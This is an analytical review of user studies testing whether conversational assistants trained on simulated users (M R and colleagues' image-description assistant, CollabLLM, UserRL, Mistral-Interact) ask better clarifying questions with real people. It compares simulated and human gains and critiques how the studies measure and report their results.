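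The trained assistant's advantage depended on how many answers people gave. After four answers, it was 0.057 for text (0.026 to 0.088) and 0.023 for images (0.009 to 0.038), and it was significant on every similarity measure after three, four or five. After zero or one answer, there was no detectable advantage on any measure. The result at zero suggests that the trained assistant wasn't simply writing better descriptions. But participants gave one answer or none in at least a quarter of the rounds, so those rounds ended before the training made a measurable difference.

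Rounds with the trained assistant were shorter only because people answered fewer questions. Each answer added about 46 seconds, and when people answered the same number of questions, rounds with the trained and untrained models differed by two seconds. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer, so each exchange took more reading and typing.

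M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which would explain why a model that was better at asking questions got fewer answers. People may also have stopped sooner because its questions took more effort to answer. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they didn't ask participants what they thought of the questions.

### Why simulated and human gains aren't like for like

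M R and colleagues calculated the same similarity measures for their simulated conversations, which allows a rough comparison between the gain with real users and the gain in simulation. The closest simulated condition has a fixed number of questions and an impatient user, since participants could also stop an assistant that kept asking. The table gives the trained assistant's advantage over the untrained one.

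| What is compared | Simulated users | People, unadjusted | People, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final description with reference description | 0.139 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Generated image with photograph | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Generated image with reference description | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Final description with photograph | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The advantage with people is between an eighth and a quarter of the simulated advantage before adjustment, and about a quarter to two-fifths after it. The adjusted figure may be the better comparison, because both assistants got the same number of answers in the simulation. The gain with people is much smaller by either measure, but this doesn't mean that most of the assistant's skill failed to transfer, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

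People's requests left out less. Half of them were at least 74 words long, and the participants could see the photograph as they wrote, so they are unlikely to have left out the horse and buggy. Even a good question can add little to a request that already covers the main things.

The comparison of descriptions also favours the simulation, because the simulated user takes its answers from the reference description. The assistant's final text therefore picks up the wording it will later be compared with. Participants never saw that description and used their own words, and the drop is steepest for this measure. The comparison of images with photographs is fairer, but the simulated requests and answers still covered only what the describer had thought worth writing down.

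The simulated users also gave more answers, roughly five or six per request on average, while people gave the trained assistant 2.81.

Finally, the assistant was instructed to write a description of 100 to 180 words, however long the request was. At least a quarter of the participants' requests already had 121 words or more, which left little room for their answers. This may have held back both assistants. With either assistant, the final descriptions were on average less similar to the photographs than the participants' own requests had been, though the drop was smaller with the trained one. M R and colleagues think this measure of similarity may be sensitive to the length and specificity of a text.

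The experiment changes both the requests and the users at once between training and use. To show how much each change matters, another version could have participants answer questions about the artificial requests, or have the simulated user answer questions about the participants' requests.

### How strong is the case for transfer?

M R and colleagues say that the training "transfers effectively to human user behavior". The evidence supports this for people describing a picture they can see, but several features of the study make it hard to draw a broader conclusion.

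Most importantly, the photograph stayed on the screen, so participants could look up the answer to any question about it, and the answer never changed. This particularly suits the kind of question the assistant had learned to ask. M R and colleagues had a language model summarise how the questions differed, and it found more questions such as "What should be included in the background?" and fewer yes-or-no questions. A participant with a photograph of a house can answer by describing the trees behind it. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card and hasn't thought about the background has to come up with one, and might prefer a suggestion.

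M R and colleagues have a fair reply to part of this. Participants could inspect the photograph for as long as they liked and still left out enough for better questions to help, so asking can be useful even when the user can see the target. They accept that real users may have uncertain or changing preferences and may want the assistant to make some decisions, and they say further experiments are needed to extend their conclusions to such users.

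The study didn't test how well the assistant decides whether to ask a question. The researchers switched off the prompt it had used in simulation to decide when to stop, so it asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it. Switching the prompt off was probably sensible, given how early the assistant had stopped in simulation.

The study compared the trained assistant only with the untrained model, which asked some poor questions, including whether a ray of sunlight was hitting a piece of framed calligraphy. Both were told to ask "one short clarifying question". Telling the untrained model to ask open questions about one part of the picture at a time might have produced some of the same improvement. M R and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of task, one model and one comparison.

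They also acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't show that a user is more satisfied. An embedding model may register a change that nobody would notice, or hardly register a missing detail that ruins the picture. Participants saw their six results beside the photographs at the end but weren't asked to rate the pictures.

M R and colleagues argue that an assistant can learn useful strategies from a simulated user that isn't a faithful copy of a person, and that human studies can then show what to correct in the simulation. For example, their impatient simulated user stopped at random, whereas people stopped sooner with the better assistant. They propose a simulated user that keeps track of what it hasn't yet communicated and stops when little of importance is left.

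### CollabLLM's writing study

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, such as reproducing an existing article. They then tested it with 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each wrote a document with no reference text to match. Each participant used one of three assistants: the base model, the same model prompted to be proactive and ask clarifying questions, or CollabLLM.

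The researchers assigned each participant a type of document (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement), and the participant chose a topic from a list. Participants then wrote private notes answering at least six questions about their plans. For a detective story, the questions included who the detective was and what crime needed solving. Participants couldn't look up a correct answer, but they had just thought about the kind of thing an assistant might ask.

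The conversation had to include at least eight exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

| | Base model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

CollabLLM's documents got an average rating of 8.50. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the base model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one.

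Wu and colleagues also report a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This matches the percentage-point gap in "very good" ratings (56.9% − 39.3%), which is the most favorable of the possible measures of document quality. The share of ratings that were at least "good" differed by only 2.9 points. The percentages in the table are consistent with 24 of 61 people giving the top rating in one group and 33 of 58 in the other. If the assistants were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The difference in engagement is somewhat stronger evidence.

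CollabLLM's advantage is even smaller when compared with the better of the two baselines on each measure. In a post about the study, Wu and colleagues put it at 0.12 points for the document, 0.14 points for the interaction and 129 seconds of the user's time. If ratings vary from person to person by about one point, a difference of 0.12 between two groups of 60 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true difference could easily be zero. In simulation, a judge model had scored CollabLLM's interactivity at 92 out of 100, against 62 for the prompted model and 46 for the base model. The training reward had included a judge's rating of interactivity.

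The time saved is more interesting, because the prompted model also asked questions. Wu and colleagues report that it often asked unnecessary ones, and a participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". So training may have improved the choice of questions, even if the documents hardly differed. CollabLLM also made one participant repeat information they had already given.

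Participants behaved more like simulated users because they were instructed to answer the assistant's questions, provide useful information, and share their notes gradually instead of pasting them in at once. The minimum of eight exchanges may also have put the base model at a disadvantage. If it produced a decent draft in its second reply, someone writing a real blog post could have stopped there, but a participant had to continue for six more exchanges. The base model's ratings did fall between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of the other two assistants rose.

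Some of the comments describe a benefit that deleted-detail tasks can't reward. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", so a question seems to have added something to the plan. In deleted-detail tasks, the simulated user's goal is complete before the conversation starts, and a question can only retrieve part of it.

CollabLLM's training also makes it ask more unnecessary questions, a drawback that a writing task of eight exchanges wouldn't reveal. After training it on coding tasks, Wu and colleagues tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the base model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If only one question in five were ambiguous, about two-thirds of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

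In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants showed no preference for an assistant trained with a plain role-playing simulator over the untrained one. This is the closest thing to a failed replication, though the study measured general helpfulness. CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing simulator. Its lead of 0.12 points over the better baseline would be easy to reconcile with that null result, but the 17.6% figure makes the two studies look contradictory.

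### Guessing games and an early test

Qian and colleagues tested their UserRL models with people in two games. In one, the model asks questions to uncover the hidden twist in a strange story. In the other, it guesses what the user is thinking of. The user's goal in both is to host the game, and the secret comes from the test set.

The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.295 on the story game with people and 0.184 with GPT-4o as the user. On the guessing game, it solved 32 of the 41 items (78%) with people and 25 (61%) with GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter model also solved 78% with people, compared with 56% with GPT-4o.

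Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hints that people gave. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while a person might add that an event happened in the past, "but not that far". They take this as a sign that the models adapt well to cooperative users. They may be right, but hints make the game easier for any model, and the human tests didn't include an untrained one. The results therefore show that people were more helpful than GPT-4o, but not whether training improved the models' questions for people. The sample of five and the risk of data leakage further weaken the evidence.

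Guessing games are a poor substitute for vague requests because the host knows the exact answer and withholds it on purpose. UserRL has an environment with vague requests, but it tested models there only with a simulated user, not with people. Training on other environments hardly helped in this one. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.74, and versions trained with four different rewards scored between 1.60 and 1.81.

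An older model, Mistral-Interact, learned to ask about vague tasks from conversations that researchers had constructed. *Tell Me More!* (2024) reports that it recovered over 70% of the missing details that users considered most important, in about 4.5 rounds of conversation, and that its closing summaries covered over 96% of what users had said they wanted. It was far better at recovering the most important details than two open models without this training, and similar to GPT-4. This was an early sign that a small model could learn to ask about what people care about. However, the tasks came with labels for how vague they were and how much each missing detail mattered, so people were probably responding to set tasks instead of bringing their own. The figures also don't measure whether users got better results.

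### Assigned goals and people's own

The table covers the studies in which people used a model trained in simulation and shows whose goal they pursued. It includes the programmers who tested Sun and colleagues' agent.

| Study | Goal | What participants could draw on | Assistants for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| M R and colleagues | Assigned photograph | The photograph, on screen throughout | Untrained model |
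| Sun and colleagues | Assigned software bug | The full description of the bug | Untrained model, GPT-5 |
| Qian and colleagues | Assigned secret in a game | The secret | None with people |
| Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM | Assigned type of document, topic from a list | Notes they had just written | Untrained model, with and without a proactive prompt |
| Suh and colleagues | Writing topic from a list | What they knew about the subject | Untrained model, differently trained ones |

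None of these studies used tasks that participants already needed to do. Wu and colleagues came closest. They encouraged participants to write something useful in their own lives and told them not to worry if the conversation departed from their notes. But they also let participants invent a character for a personal statement to protect their privacy, and the study ended once the document was written, without anyone having to publish the post or send the statement to a university.

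An assigned goal gives people both the answers to an assistant's questions and a way to check the result. A participant trying to match a photograph could see that the trees were missing from the picture, and a programmer could compare a fix with the description of the bug. When people pursue their own goals, they may not notice what a question would have improved. Someone whose assistant picked a dull topic for a blog post may never learn that it could have asked about a better one, and would rate the conversation highly.

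Payment also changes how long people are willing to answer questions. Mechanical Turk workers got $10 for a conversation with at least eight exchanges. M R and colleagues promised a bonus for a close match to stop participants from clicking straight through to the picture, but half the rounds still ended after three answers or fewer. Someone who needs a picture for a birthday card earns no bonus and may well answer one question or none, and the trained assistant had no detectable advantage with so few answers.
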